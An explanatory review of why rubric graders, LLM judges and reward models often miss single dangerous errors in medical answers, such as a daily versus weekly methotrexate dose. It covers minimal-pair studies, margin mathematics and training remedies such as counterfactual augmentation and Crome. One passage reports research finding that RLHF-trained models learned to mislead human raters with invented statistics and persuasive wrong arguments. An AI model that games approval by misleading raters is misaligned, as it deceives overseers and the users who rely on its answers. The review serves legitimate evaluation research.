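Medical benchmarks often give the judge a rubric so that it doesn't have to rely on a general impression. An answer can meet every criterion on such a list and still contain an error that changes the patient's treatment. Suppose someone asks how to start methotrexate for arthritis, and an imaginary rubric awards points as follows:

| Criterion | Points available | "Once weekly" answer | "Once daily" answer |
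|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends folic acid | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Recommends regular blood tests | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Warns against pregnancy during treatment | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Explains that the drug takes weeks to work | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 17 | 17 | 17 |

The rubric's author wrote the criteria before either answer existed and did not include one about the dosing schedule. The grader checks each answer against one criterion at a time. Both answers meet every criterion, so their totals are equal. The grader may be able to recognize that a daily dose is dangerous, but no criterion lets it deduct points for that error.

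Adding the 5-point criterion "states that the dose is weekly" to the rubric would separate the two answers. The weekly answer would score 22 out of 22 and the daily one 17. But a correct weekly answer that left out folic acid and blood tests would score only 14, less than the dangerous daily answer. Points for good advice can outweigh the error unless the rubric makes that error an automatic failure.

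In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 to questions from three medical benchmarks and had another model insert one error into a copy of each answer, leaving the rest unchanged. The 13 types of error included wrong doses, missed contraindications (reasons not to use a treatment) and invented evidence. Twelve clinical reviewers examined 117 of the pairs, two to a pair. In 80% of the reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

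On all three benchmarks, the most common result was a tie. The researchers also calculated the share of pairs in which the original scored higher, counting each tie as half. If W is the share of pairs in which the original won and L the share in which it lost, this comes to

(1 + W − L) / 2

The best result was 0.599, on HealthBench, where chance is 0.5. The share of pairs the original won was therefore only about 20 percentage points larger than the share it lost (W − L ≈ 0.20). HealthBench Professional was close to chance. Its rubrics average 2.2 criteria per question, compared with 11.5 for HealthBench, so they are less likely to mention the altered fact.

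On HealthBench, the original answer won most pairs for only three of the 13 error types. Wrong doses and wrong thresholds (such as an incorrect blood pressure target) were among the hardest errors to detect, although the clinicians largely agreed that they could change treatment. In one example, an answer with a hundredfold overdose scored the same as the safe version.

A more capable grader did not solve the problem. When Farrow and colleagues regraded 2,039 HealthBench pairs with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2, ties were still the most common result. An experiment on 490 other answer pairs supports the same explanation. Highly specific rubrics scored 0.792 on the hardest errors, measured in the same way. When the researchers removed the criteria that checked particular facts, the score fell to 0.662 and ties rose from 3.6% to 39%.

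When the criteria named the error types in advance, the grader caught 62% of treatment errors and 91% of invented evidence, but it also flagged some real studies as invented, particularly recent ones. Another approach split each answer into claims and searched for evidence on each one. Among 380 pairs whose two answers had received equal rubric scores, this approach caught about 78% of the inserted errors, but it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had checked the originals for errors, so some of those flags may have been correct.

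When developers use rubric scores as training rewards and the weekly and daily answers tie, the reward does not favor the safe answer.

### Facts that a text leaves out

If a note changes "allergic to penicillin" to "not allergic to penicillin", a judge has a false statement to find, but if the note leaves out the allergy, there is no statement to check. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested both kinds of error in clinical notes like those AI scribes draft from consultations. They built 500 pairs of notes that differ in one fact. The flawed note omits a fact in 298 pairs and adds or alters one in the other 202. The judges also received the transcript, so they had the information needed to spot an omission.

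The researchers tried eight set-ups with a GPT-family judge, varying the instructions, the form of the answer and the number of times they asked. They repeated two of the set-ups with a Gemini-family judge. The figures below give the share of pairs in which the judge scored the flawed note lower than the correct one, with ties counting as half.

| Judge | Added or altered content | Omitted fact |
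|---|---|---|
| GPT family, eight set-ups | 0.79 to 0.94 | 0.50 to 0.63 |
| Gemini family, two set-ups | 0.95 and 0.96 | 0.55 and 0.68 |

In practice, a judge sees one note, with no correct copy to compare it with. Two GPT set-ups that asked for a yes-or-no verdict on completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the complete ones. One Gemini set-up was more useful. It caught about 20% of the omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 1% to 4%.

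The best GPT set-up scored somewhat higher on critical omissions (0.68) than on minor ones (0.57). Its score fell to 0.53 when the omitted fact still appeared elsewhere in the note, even if the missing sentence was the one a reader would rely on.

Fox and colleagues argue that the question "is anything missing?" gives a language model no text to check. The FBI results fit this explanation. GPT-4-Turbo missed 64% to 99% of removed facts when grading a single answer, and still missed 52% when it had the original answer as a reference. Doctors may not share this weakness. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues, cited by Fox and colleagues, doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors.

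Listing the facts in the transcript and then checking the note for each one improved detection. A multi-step version caught 24.6% of notes with omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. A single prompt asking the judge to do both steps caught 36.9%, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. The single prompt was run with a reasoning budget, unlike the eight original set-ups. With reasoning turned off, it appears to have scored only 0.55 on omission pairs, so the instruction alone was not enough.

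### Errors in real documents

Like reward models, judges may catch inserted errors more easily than natural ones. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) compared six open-weight judges with clinical experts on German hospital documents. In one task, the judges looked for errors in letters to cancer patients. Qwen3-235B caught 90% of the errors that experts had marked as major or critical (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%), but it also raised many false alarms. MedGemma, with the same type of prompt, caught only 13%.

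In this task, the version of Qwen3-235B trained to reason before answering caught 62% of the harmful errors, compared with 90% for the ordinary version, though it raised fewer false alarms. Another judge, gpt-oss-120B, rated the accuracy of summaries of hospital reports an average of 0.66 points higher than experts did on a five-point scale.

Judges did better in other studies. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Diekmann and colleagues tested five open models as judges, including Llama 3 70B and Mixtral. The researchers wrote 35 plausible medical answers that contradicted the scientific consensus, and all five judges flagged almost all of them. The only failure involved a subtle misstatement about how Kyasanur Forest disease spreads. Answers written to contradict the consensus may contain several clues that they are wrong, so this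 failure may be the closest match to a single altered detail. The same judges were much less reliable on missing content, where they agreed with clinicians only 68% of the time on average.

The review also describes a GPT-4o judge that caught errors human reviewers had missed, including drugs that did not belong in an answer about asthma. A judge can therefore be a useful second reader, but this example came from an informal check of 94 sets of questions and answers and gives no detection rate. Farrow and colleagues cite another positive result, from Sharma's *RubricRobustness*, in which HealthBench scores changed a lot when sentences were negated but much less when irrelevant text was added. This could be consistent with their own findings if the negated sentences contained facts that the rubrics covered.

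General agreement with experts is weaker evidence that a judge catches dangerous errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and found that judges often agreed moderately to strongly with experts where the studies checked. But if 2% of answers contain a dangerous error, a judge that approves every answer will agree with a perfect expert 98% of the time.

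### Results for newer judges

The judges in the FBI study date from 2024 or earlier, so its miss rates are not a reliable guide to current systems. The studies by Ghafouri and by Pakull and colleagues are both from November 2026 but cover only open-weight models. Pakull and colleagues chose these because European privacy law restricts sending patient data to outside companies. Fox and colleagues ran their main tests with reasoning turned off, to match the cost and speed limits of systems in use.

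In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, Afrasyab (2026) had two more recent judges, GPT-5.4-nano and Claude Sonnet 5, grade the same 2,400 medical answers for unsafe overconfidence, such as a firm diagnosis without enough information. Half of the answers came from a prompt that told the model to check whether it had enough evidence. This prompt reduced the share of unsafe answers by 24.7 percentage points under GPT-5.4-nano's grading, but by only 13.1 under Claude Sonnet 5's. GPT-5.4-nano flagged every answer that three clinicians considered unsafe in a blinded review, but also 45% of those they considered safe.

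That experiment did not use minimal pairs, so it can't show whether either judge would detect a changed dose. It does show that newer judges can differ in how serious a fault must be before they label an answer unsafe. None of the studies in this section tested the strongest models available in December 2026, which may miss fewer errors.

### Not knowing, not noticing and not penalising

A judge model that gives the daily methotrexate answer a high grade may not have learned that arthritis patients take the drug weekly. It may have learned this but fail to apply it to the word "daily". Or it may detect the error but deduct too little. These failures can produce the same grade, but each needs a different remedy.

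When a judge improves after someone supplies a missing fact, the most likely explanation is that it lacked that knowledge. In Farrow and colleagues' experiment with 490 answer pairs, Qwen3-14B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4.1 differed widely with a generic rubric. The gap narrowed when the rubric listed specific facts, because the judges relied less on their own knowledge. But supplying a fact also directs the judge to the relevant part of the answer, so an improvement doesn't prove that the judge lacked the knowledge.

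It is easier to establish that a judge failed to notice an error when the judge has the correct information. One kind of edit in the FBI study miscopies a number from the question, so the judge can find the error without outside knowledge. GPT-4-Turbo still missed between 14% and 31% of these errors in single-answer grading, depending on the prompt. The omission tests also give the judge the information it needs, since they include the full transcript.

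A judge's explanation gives the most direct evidence that it detected an error but did not penalise it. Ghafouri read 40 explanations from judges that had passed a faulty run as safe. Nine of them mentioned that the reported value contradicted the patient's record. The sample is small, but the result matches the FBI cases in which GPT-4-Turbo mentioned a mistake without lowering the score. A rubric with no relevant criterion also leaves the error unpenalised, even if the grader detects it.

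A developer could separate these failures by first asking the judge how often people with arthritis take methotrexate. A wrong reply would point to missing knowledge. If the reply is right, the developer could then have the same judge grade the answer that recommends daily doses and explain its grade. An explanation that never mentions the schedule suggests that the judge didn't notice the error. If the judge mentions the error but still gives a high grade, that suggests it penalized the error too little. Explanations are imperfect evidence, because a model can leave out something that affected its grade.

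Telling the judge that any dosing error means failure could fix too small a penalty, but a stricter instruction can also make a judge flag more answers whether or not they contain errors. Fox and colleagues tested a judge on clinical texts in which doctors had labelled the errors. Telling it to check for completeness as well as accuracy raised detection from 87.8% to 96.8%, but also raised false alarms from 52.8% to 72.9%. When the false-alarm rate was held at 10% for both prompts, the judge caught the same share of errors with each. The developer therefore has to check that the weekly answer still passes under the stricter instruction.

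## Why would a reward model miss the detail?

A reward model can give two near-identical answers almost the same score because its final step gives little weight to the difference between them, or because the people who labelled its training data did not notice the error. Near-identical pairs also tend to change the model less during training than pairs whose answers look very different. Even so, the best recent reward models usually score the correct version higher.

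### How closeness limits the margin

An ordinary reward model condenses the prompt and answer into an internal vector, h. Its scoring layer multiplies each entry of h by a learned weight and adds up the results. If w is the vector of weights, the score is w · h plus a constant, and the constant cancels out of the margin. With h₁ for the chosen answer and h₂ for the rejected one,

margin = w · (h₁ − h₂) = |w| × |h₁ − h₂| × cos θ

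where θ is the angle between w and the difference. A cosine is never above 1, so the margin can never be larger than |w| × |h₁ − h₂|.

Suppose both vectors have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.98. The distance between them is √(2 − 2 × 0.98), or 0.2. If |w| is 10, the margin can reach 2, but its actual size depends on the angle:

| Cosine between w and the difference | Margin | Predicted preference for the correct answer |
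|---|---|---|
| 1 (same direction) | 2 | 88% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 65% |
| 0.05 (nearly perpendicular) | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| −0.3 | −0.6 | 35% |

Closeness limits the size of the margin, while the angle determines which answer wins.

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) measured such angles in a version of the Skywork model that ranked first in the original RM-Bench study. The model's internal vectors have 4,096 entries, and two random directions of that size typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. The directions for six general qualities, including helpfulness, confidence and verbosity, had cosines of 0.245 to 0.340 with w, so the score clearly depends on them. Nadaf did not look for a direction that represents a specific fact, such as how often to take a drug. If that direction were no closer to w than a random one, the margin in the example above would be only 0.03.

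The distance isn't fixed either, because training also adjusts the layers that produce h, and those layers can learn to move "weekly" and "daily" far apart. The averaging calculation for text embeddings therefore doesn't apply, and h comes from the last position in the text rather than from an average. There is also some evidence that similar answers are not always harder to rank. While building the factuality items for RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues tried taking all four answers from one language model and from several. They found no clear difference in difficulty, even though answers from the same model are probably more alike.

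A linear probe trained on h, like those researchers train on text embeddings, could show whether the distance or the angle explains the small margin. If the probe can tell weekly answers from daily ones but the margin stays near zero, w gives the distinction too little weight. If the probe can't tell them apart, an earlier layer has probably lost the distinction.

### Why near-identical pairs teach the model less

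Training changes w a little after each batch of pairs, in the direction that lowers the loss. The pull that one pair exerts on w is the size of its gradient:

pull = (1 − sigmoid(margin)) × |h₁ − h₂|

The first factor is the prediction error. It is 0.5 when the two scores are equal, close to 0 when the chosen answer scores much higher, and close to 1 when it scores much lower. The second factor is the same distance that limits the margin.

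Suppose a near-identical pair is at a distance of 0.2, and another pair, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, is at a distance of 1. If the model currently scores both as ties, the first has a pull of 0.1 and the second a pull of 0.5. One training step raises the second pair's margin 25 times as much as the first's, because the change in w is multiplied by the distance again when the model rescores each pair. The near-identical pair's pull could not exceed 0.2 even if the model ranked it completely the wrong way round.

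This imbalance shrinks as training goes on. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that the error factor is larger for pairs with similar scores, so it acts as an automatic search for hard examples. Once the distant pair has a margin of 3, its pull falls to 0.05, half that of the near-identical pair.

Pulls also add up only when they point the same way. The answers in a large share of preference pairs differ in length and formatting, so if longer answers win more often than they lose, thousands of pairs push w in the same direction. A dosing schedule may decide only a handful of pairs. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), if the rejected answers are all obviously bad, the data may teach a model about refusals and format but not about subtle truthfulness.

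*When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tests the argument about distance on real preference data. It shows that the formula is exact for the scoring layer and that, if the model's internal vectors change smoothly, the same product limits the gradient in the layers below. Among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, the gradient still grew with distance. On RewardBench, the reasoning pairs, some of which match correct code with subtly faulty code, were the closest together and had the smallest gradients. Safety pairs, such as a refusal and a harmful answer, were much farther apart.

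Their remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by the average distance divided by that pair's own distance. If the average is 0.6, the two tied pairs above get weights of 3 and 0.6, so both end up with a pull of 0.3. The researchers trained two small models (2 and 3 billion parameters) on each of two datasets, and accuracy on the reasoning pairs rose in all four cases, by 3.3 to 7.6 points.

The gains were much smaller on RM-Bench, where the tested model's Normal accuracy rose from 59.5% to 60.7% and its accuracy on code stayed at about 50%. Distance therefore seems to explain only part of the problem. By giving near-identical pairs more weight, NormBT would also amplify unreliable labels, because some of these pairs differ in nothing important and others contain an error that the rater missed.

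### When raters do not notice the error

Suppose raters notice that the daily methotrexate answer is wrong 20% of the time and otherwise guess. They will prefer the weekly answer in 20% + 80%/2 = 60% of comparisons. Over many such labels, the average loss for this pair is

−0.6 × log(sigmoid(margin)) − 0.4 × log(sigmoid(−margin))

This loss is lowest when sigmoid(margin) is 0.6, which gives a margin of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. More labels would make the estimate of the margin more precise but would not make the margin larger.

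| Raters who notice the error | Comparisons the correct answer wins | Best-fitting margin |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 0.41 |
| 50% | 75% | 1.10 |
| 90% | 95% | 2.94 |

A reward model that learned a margin of 0.41 would rank this pair correctly every time, even though individual raters are right only 60% of the time. But a preference for neat formatting could easily outweigh such a small margin.

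The assumption that inattentive raters guess is also optimistic, because they may favour the wrong answer if it is longer or sounds more confident. If more than 62.5% of the raters who miss the error choose the wrong answer, it wins most comparisons overall, and the best-fitting margin becomes negative.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives a more general version of this argument. Some comparisons are hard because the two answers are about equally good, and others because the important difference is hard to see. In Xing's model,

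log-odds of a choice = default + attention × true difference

where the default covers habits such as favouring a familiar format. Leaving the default aside, a true difference of 4 with attention of 0.1 produces the same choices as a true difference of 0.4 with full attention. The Bradley-Terry rule treats both as a small difference in quality, and choices alone cannot separate them.

Xing also shows that a reward model can learn the wrong ranking even when most raters are right about every pair. Suppose A is the best of three answers and C is the worst. Raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time. If each pair is equally common, the best-fitting scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B scores higher than A because it beats C so much more often. This could happen if A were correct but plain and B were polished but contained a hidden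 error. It is less likely when A and B are a minimal pair, because both would then do about equally well against C.

Votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, show some of this inconsistency. Xing analysed 15,001 votes and found more circular preferences than chance would produce if each chatbot had a single quality score (p = 0.008). The effect was small, and combining votes from different people and prompts could also have caused it.

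In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often people miss errors. Raters had three minutes to check an answer about a long passage, or ten to check a program. They could run the programs and earned more for correct verdicts. Before the language models went through reinforcement learning, raters accepted 41.0% to 46.7% of the wrong answers about passages and 29.6% of the wrong programs. After the models were trained with rewards for what people tend to approve, raters accepted 65.1% to 70.2% of the wrong answers and 47.9% of the wrong programs. The training made the models more persuasive but hardly improved their accuracy.

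Some of the trained models' wrong answers cited invented statistics, and others argued consistently for the wrong choice. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the remaining errors misled people far less often. Training on imperfect labels can therefore make the next round of labelling harder. The study used small language models from 2023, and raters judged one answer at a time, so these rates do not directly measure the share of raters who would miss a wrong dose in a minimal pair.

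Deliberately inserted errors give a closer comparison. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI paid contractors to add subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written. Other contractors, from the pool that produced ChatGPT's training data, then reviewed the code. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. Both ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise answers, caught substantially more of the bugs than these reviewers did.

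The test was not designed to favour the models, because the contractors who inserted the bugs had to check that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers did not enforce this strictly. McAleese and colleagues attribute the reviewers' weaker results mainly to shorter reviews, and then to gaps in specialist knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that experienced raters had marked "flawless", and most of those tasks did not involve code.

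The same calculation applies when a judge model supplies the labels. In one part of the FBI test, GPT-4-Turbo detected 41% of the errors made by changing numbers. If a labeller detected errors at that rate and guessed on the rest, the best-fitting margin would be 0.87.

### How often people prefer an answer, not how much harm it avoids

Better detection would not fully solve the problem, because a fatal dose and a typo can receive the same label. If every rater rejects both, the loss keeps falling as either margin grows. The final margins therefore depend on things like the distance between the vectors and the length of training, not on what could happen to the patient.

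A typo can lower the score more than a fatal dose if raters miss the dose more often. If 90% of raters notice the typo and 20% notice the fatal dose, the best-fitting margins are 2.94 for the typo and 0.41 for the dose. If the two effects are additive, a safe answer with a typo would score about 2.5 lower than a well-spelled answer with a fatal dose.

In defense of the Bradley-Terry rule, the frequency of a preference does reflect its strength when raters can see the difference between two answers, because they agree more often when that difference is large. Xing examined an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They chose correctly more often when the gap was larger, but a single choice contained 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer and only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap. The strength of a preference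 can therefore be estimated only from many choices, and people varied sixfold in how sharply their choices responded to the same gap.

Response times contained more information about the size of the gap, at 0.035 bits per choice. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. Xing suggests recording such times during annotation. They might not help with a wrong dose, since someone who never notices the word "daily" may respond just as they would to two equally good answers.

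Developers can also ask raters how much better the chosen answer is. Xie and colleagues tested two ways of adding these ratings to the training loss on two reward models. Llama 2's method, which uses a wider margin for stronger preferences, lowered both models' average accuracy on RewardBench by about 1 point. Using the ratings to scale the loss raised average accuracy by 0.3 points in one model and lowered it by 0.4 in the other. The researchers suspect that the ratings were noisy.

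Severity labels might still help despite that result. The ratings measured overall quality, not potential harm. RewardBench also counts only which answer scores higher, so a model would get no extra credit for learning a margin of 5 for a fatal dose and 0.5 for a typo. A fair test would compare a safe answer that contains a typo with an answer that gives a wrong dose.

### What explanations of reward models reveal

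A reward model outputs only a score, so researchers edit answers and measure how the score changes. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, used GPT-4o to edit answers along 15 attributes, such as correctness, harmlessness and assertiveness. Each edit makes the preferred answer worse or the other answer better. If the edit reverses the reward model's preference, the attribute probably affected that preference.

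Two reward models can prefer the same answer for different reasons, and an ordinary accuracy test would not show the difference because it would score both as correct. In one comparison, two reward models with the same design but different training data both preferred an answer that withheld private information about a phone number. For one model, making the answer less appropriate in tone or changing its assertiveness reversed the preference. For the other, only two of the five most influential edits reversed it, and these concerned sensitive information and how informative the answer was.

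The method also exposed plain failures. In a comparison about betting on dog fights, one model's score for the better answer rose when GPT-4o added incorrect information to it. In another test, the researchers compared 110 answers like "What do you mean?" with versions containing "the hell". A 1.4-billion-parameter model scored the rude version higher 75% of the time. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model did so 15% of the time, even though the change is small and easy to notice.

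Most of the edits were much larger than that. On the two datasets with short answers, the average word-level edit distance was 0.61 to 0.65, where 0 means no change. An edit meant to reduce correctness could also have changed the tone or detail, so a reversal does not prove that the intended attribute caused it.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a stricter check in *RewardExplainer*. They train a language model to propose which feature the reward model favours in a given pair of answers, such as a step-by-step layout. A second model adds that feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes only if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. For one reward model, explanations from the best version of RewardExplainer passed 48.4% of the time, compared with 35.6% for GPT-4o and 21.1% for Jiang and colleagues' attributes.

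He and colleagues used the method on 50 pairs scored by another reward model and identified six writing habits that could mislead it. They include padding, formal wording, repeating the user's details and adding precise-sounding uncertainty. For example, "You should expect around 70% accuracy" sounds more decisive than "You can expect around 70% accuracy" but contains no more information. The method looks for features that recur across many answers, so it is better suited to finding a general preference for confident wording than a failure to detect one wrong dose.

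Some reward models are designed to make it easier to see what a score reflects by scoring several qualities separately. ArmoRM has 19 heads, labelled with qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and safety, and combines their scores using weights that depend on the prompt. A head may also measure qualities other than the one on its label. All the heads read the same internal vector, and *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025), which studies models of this kind, assumes that the detailed scores rise with overall preference.

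Nadaf compared the internal directions for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. Although ArmoRM has separate heads for different qualities, the cosines between its directions ranged from 0.341 to 0.954, so none of the four was close to independent of the others. In the Skywork model, which gives a single score, the cosines ranged from 0.534 to 0.917.

Giving the heads perpendicular weights would not fix this by itself. Suppose one head reads the first entry of a vector and another reads the second. If good answers usually raise both entries, the two scores will rise together. When the variance along that shared direction is nine times the variance along the direction that separates the entries, the scores have a correlation of 0.8. A correctness head could then do well on ordinary pairs by following general quality.

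Tracing a score back through the model's layers can also mislead. Nadaf split Skywork's score into the contributions of 64 components and found that the last few layers contributed most. But when Nadaf swapped each component's activity between the two answers in a helpfulness pair, the earliest layers had the largest effect on the score. Across three pairs, the two measures of importance had an average rank correlation of −0.26. A component can therefore add a lot to the score without being where the model distinguishes the answers. A large contribution from a correctness head is not evidence that it detected the error, and testing whether it did requires minimal pairs.

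## Does training a reward model on minimal pairs help?

Training on edited pairs can help a reward model, but only with the right mix of pairs. In text classification, where researchers first tried this, models improved on the kinds of edit in their training data and sometimes got worse on other kinds. A reward model also needs some pairs labelled as ties so that it learns which edits to ignore.

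### Film reviews with the opinion reversed

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, tested counterfactual augmentation on classifiers that label film reviews as positive or negative. They paid crowd workers to rewrite 2,440 IMDb reviews so that each one expressed the opposite opinion. Workers had to keep the review coherent and change only what was necessary, which took about five minutes per review. One worker called a scene the "wildest" in any sports film instead of the "worst" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

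The table shows accuracy for a linear classifier, which only counts words, and for BERT.

| Training reviews | Linear, original reviews | Linear, edited reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 1,700 original and 1,700 edited | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |

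After training on original reviews, the linear classifier did no better than guessing on the edited ones. BERT, which was pretrained on a large body of other text, lost only about 5 points. Training on both original and edited reviews fixed most of the failure. Compared with training on the same number of original reviews, it lowered each classifier's accuracy on original reviews by less than 2 points and raised accuracy on edited ones by 33 points for the linear classifier and 9 points for BERT.

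The gain comes from cancelling out accidental patterns. The linear classifier had learned that "horror" signals a negative review. Suppose the word appears in 70 negative reviews and 30 positive ones. Workers reverse the opinion in each review but leave the genre alone, which adds 70 positive reviews and 30 negative ones containing the word. "Horror" now appears in 100 reviews of each kind, so it no longer helps the classifier tell them apart.

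The benefit extended to other kinds of text. On Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets, BERT scored 3.6 to 5.1 points higher when trained on the combined set than when trained on the same amount of unedited data.

### What the edits leave out

Cancellation also removes useful patterns if the edits never change them. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) gives an example in which a woman stands next to her two children, who are eating pizza. The statement "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from this. Changing "eating" to "drinking" makes it false, and so does changing "two" to "three". But if every edit in the training data changes the verb, the number stays the same whether the statement is true or false, so a model can learn to ignore numbers.

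Joshi and He prove a version of this for a simple linear model. If the edited features carry less than about 77% of the useful signal, the model makes larger errors than one trained without edits, even on data where the accidental patterns no longer hold.

They then sorted the edits to SNLI sentence pairs by type and trained a language model on one type at a time. Each training set had 1,400 examples, half of them edited. The table shows accuracy on four types of edit.

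| Training data | Replaced words | Inserted words | Changed numbers | Changed negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Replaced words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Inserted words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1 | 76.4 | 71.3 | 66.8 |

The last two columns are the closest to a wrong dose or a dropped "not", and the model trained without edits did best in both. A team that tested only on the type of edit it had trained on would have seen gains of 4 points or more for replaced and inserted words and missed the losses elsewhere.

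Results were better on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, where training on replaced words raised accuracy on changed numbers from 61.0% to 70.8%. Only 683 of the 9,427 training examples were edited versions, so a small share of edits in mostly ordinary data may do less damage than a half-and-half mixture. This comparison is uncertain because the two tasks also differ in other ways.

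Other studies found little advantage in edited data. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, report that edited sentence pairs improved accuracy on new datasets, but so did a similar number of unedited pairs. The edited data sometimes made models less robust on deliberately difficult examples. They see no obvious reason to collect edited pairs for training if an edit takes as long as writing a new example, but they still recommend edited pairs for testing.

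A stronger starting model may also gain less from edits. Joshi and He found that, on a new dataset, BERT scored 60.2% when trained with edits and 59.7% without them. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, scored 70.0% with edits and 73.8% without. Both models are several generations old, so these results are only weak evidence about current ones.

Edits can create new accidental patterns. The easiest way to turn a true statement into a false one is to add "not", and many workers did, so negation words were even more strongly associated with contradiction in the edited SNLI data. Joshi and He tested models on sentences that contain a negation word but are not contradictions. Training on edits lowered accuracy from 57.5% to 49.6% on one such test and from 63.3% to 55.7% on another. If every dangerous edit in a reward model's training data removed a "do not", the model could learn to reward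 warnings in general, including false ones.

Joshi and He found that accuracy on a new dataset rose as they included more types of edit while keeping the training set the same size. The edits don't have to be minimal either. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to rewrite film reviews with larger changes and more varied wording. In some settings, these rewrites were better training data than people's careful minimal edits. A minimal pair is ideal for a test because it isolates one difference, but a model trained on thousands of pairs that isolate the same few differences learns only a narrow range of distinctions.

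### How Crome builds its training pairs

Reward models can use the same idea because preference pairs already have the right form. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, do this with a method called Crome. It has five steps:

1. A language model names the attributes that determine an answer's quality, such as factuality and relevance. The main experiments used Gemini 2.0 Flash.
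2. The language model takes an existing preference pair and rewrites the better answer to make it worse on one attribute, or the weaker answer to make it better on one. Each rewrite forms a new pair with its original.
3. Crome attaches an unrelated question to some of the original and new pairs and labels the two answers a tie.
4. A reward model trained only on the original data scores the new pairs. Crome keeps those that this model ranks wrongly or is unsure about.
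5. The final reward model trains on the original pairs and the remaining new ones.

Chosen and rejected pairs use the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. For a tie, the loss is the average of the losses for the two possible labels:

tie loss = −½ × [log(sigmoid(margin)) + log(sigmoid(−margin))]

This is lowest, at 0.69, when the margin is 0. A margin of 3 in either direction raises it to 1.55.

Ties are necessary because a reward model that reacts to every edit is no more useful than one that reacts to none. Suppose a reward model deducts 0.5 for any change to a correct answer. It will pass every test that compares "once weekly" with "once daily". But it will also deduct 0.5 for replacing "by mouth" with "orally", so the reworded safe answer and the dangerous answer will get the same score, just as they would from a model that ignores all edits.

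Some rewrites also need to improve the answer, because if the rewritten answer always lost, the reward model could learn to recognise rewriting instead of errors. Rewriting does leave traces, as Kaushik and colleagues found when BERT could tell edited film reviews from originals 77% of the time.

The unrelated questions discourage a reward model from favouring certain words whatever the question. The weekly and daily methotrexate answers are equally useless as replies to "How do I renew a passport?", so labelling them a tie penalises a model that scores an answer higher just because it contains "weekly". The same labelling discourages a general preference for length or formatting, and Crome doesn't require a list of such preferences in advance.

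However, these ties don't directly teach the model to ignore style when an answer is relevant. A model could reward neat formatting only in answers that address the question and still score every unrelated pair as a tie. Srivastava and colleagues tried a second kind of tie to address this. They rewrote the rejected answer to match the chosen answer's content while keeping its own style, then labelled the rewrite and the chosen answer a tie for the original question. The rewrite may not match the content exactly, which would make the tie label wrong.

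Srivastava and colleagues call the pairs from step 2 minimal, but in a different sense from the methotrexate pair. The rewriting model is meant to change one attribute and leave the others alone, but changing an attribute such as clarity can affect every sentence. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that other features, such as length, may change too. When Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o make similar edits, the average edit distance on short answers was more than 0.6, far more than a one-word change would produce. Judging by the results for film reviews, larger edits may not be a drawback in training. But success with them doesn't show that a reward model has learned to detect a one-word change.

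### Crome's results

Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with standard training and with RRM, an earlier method that adds comparisons that do not depend on the question. They tested ordinary reward models and pairwise ones, which read both answers together. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for models built on Gemma 2 9B. Chat Hard is the part of RewardBench where conversational answers differ subtly.

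| Model type | Training | Average | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Standard | 79.1 | 58.9 | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| Ordinary | RRM | 83.5 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 94.4 |
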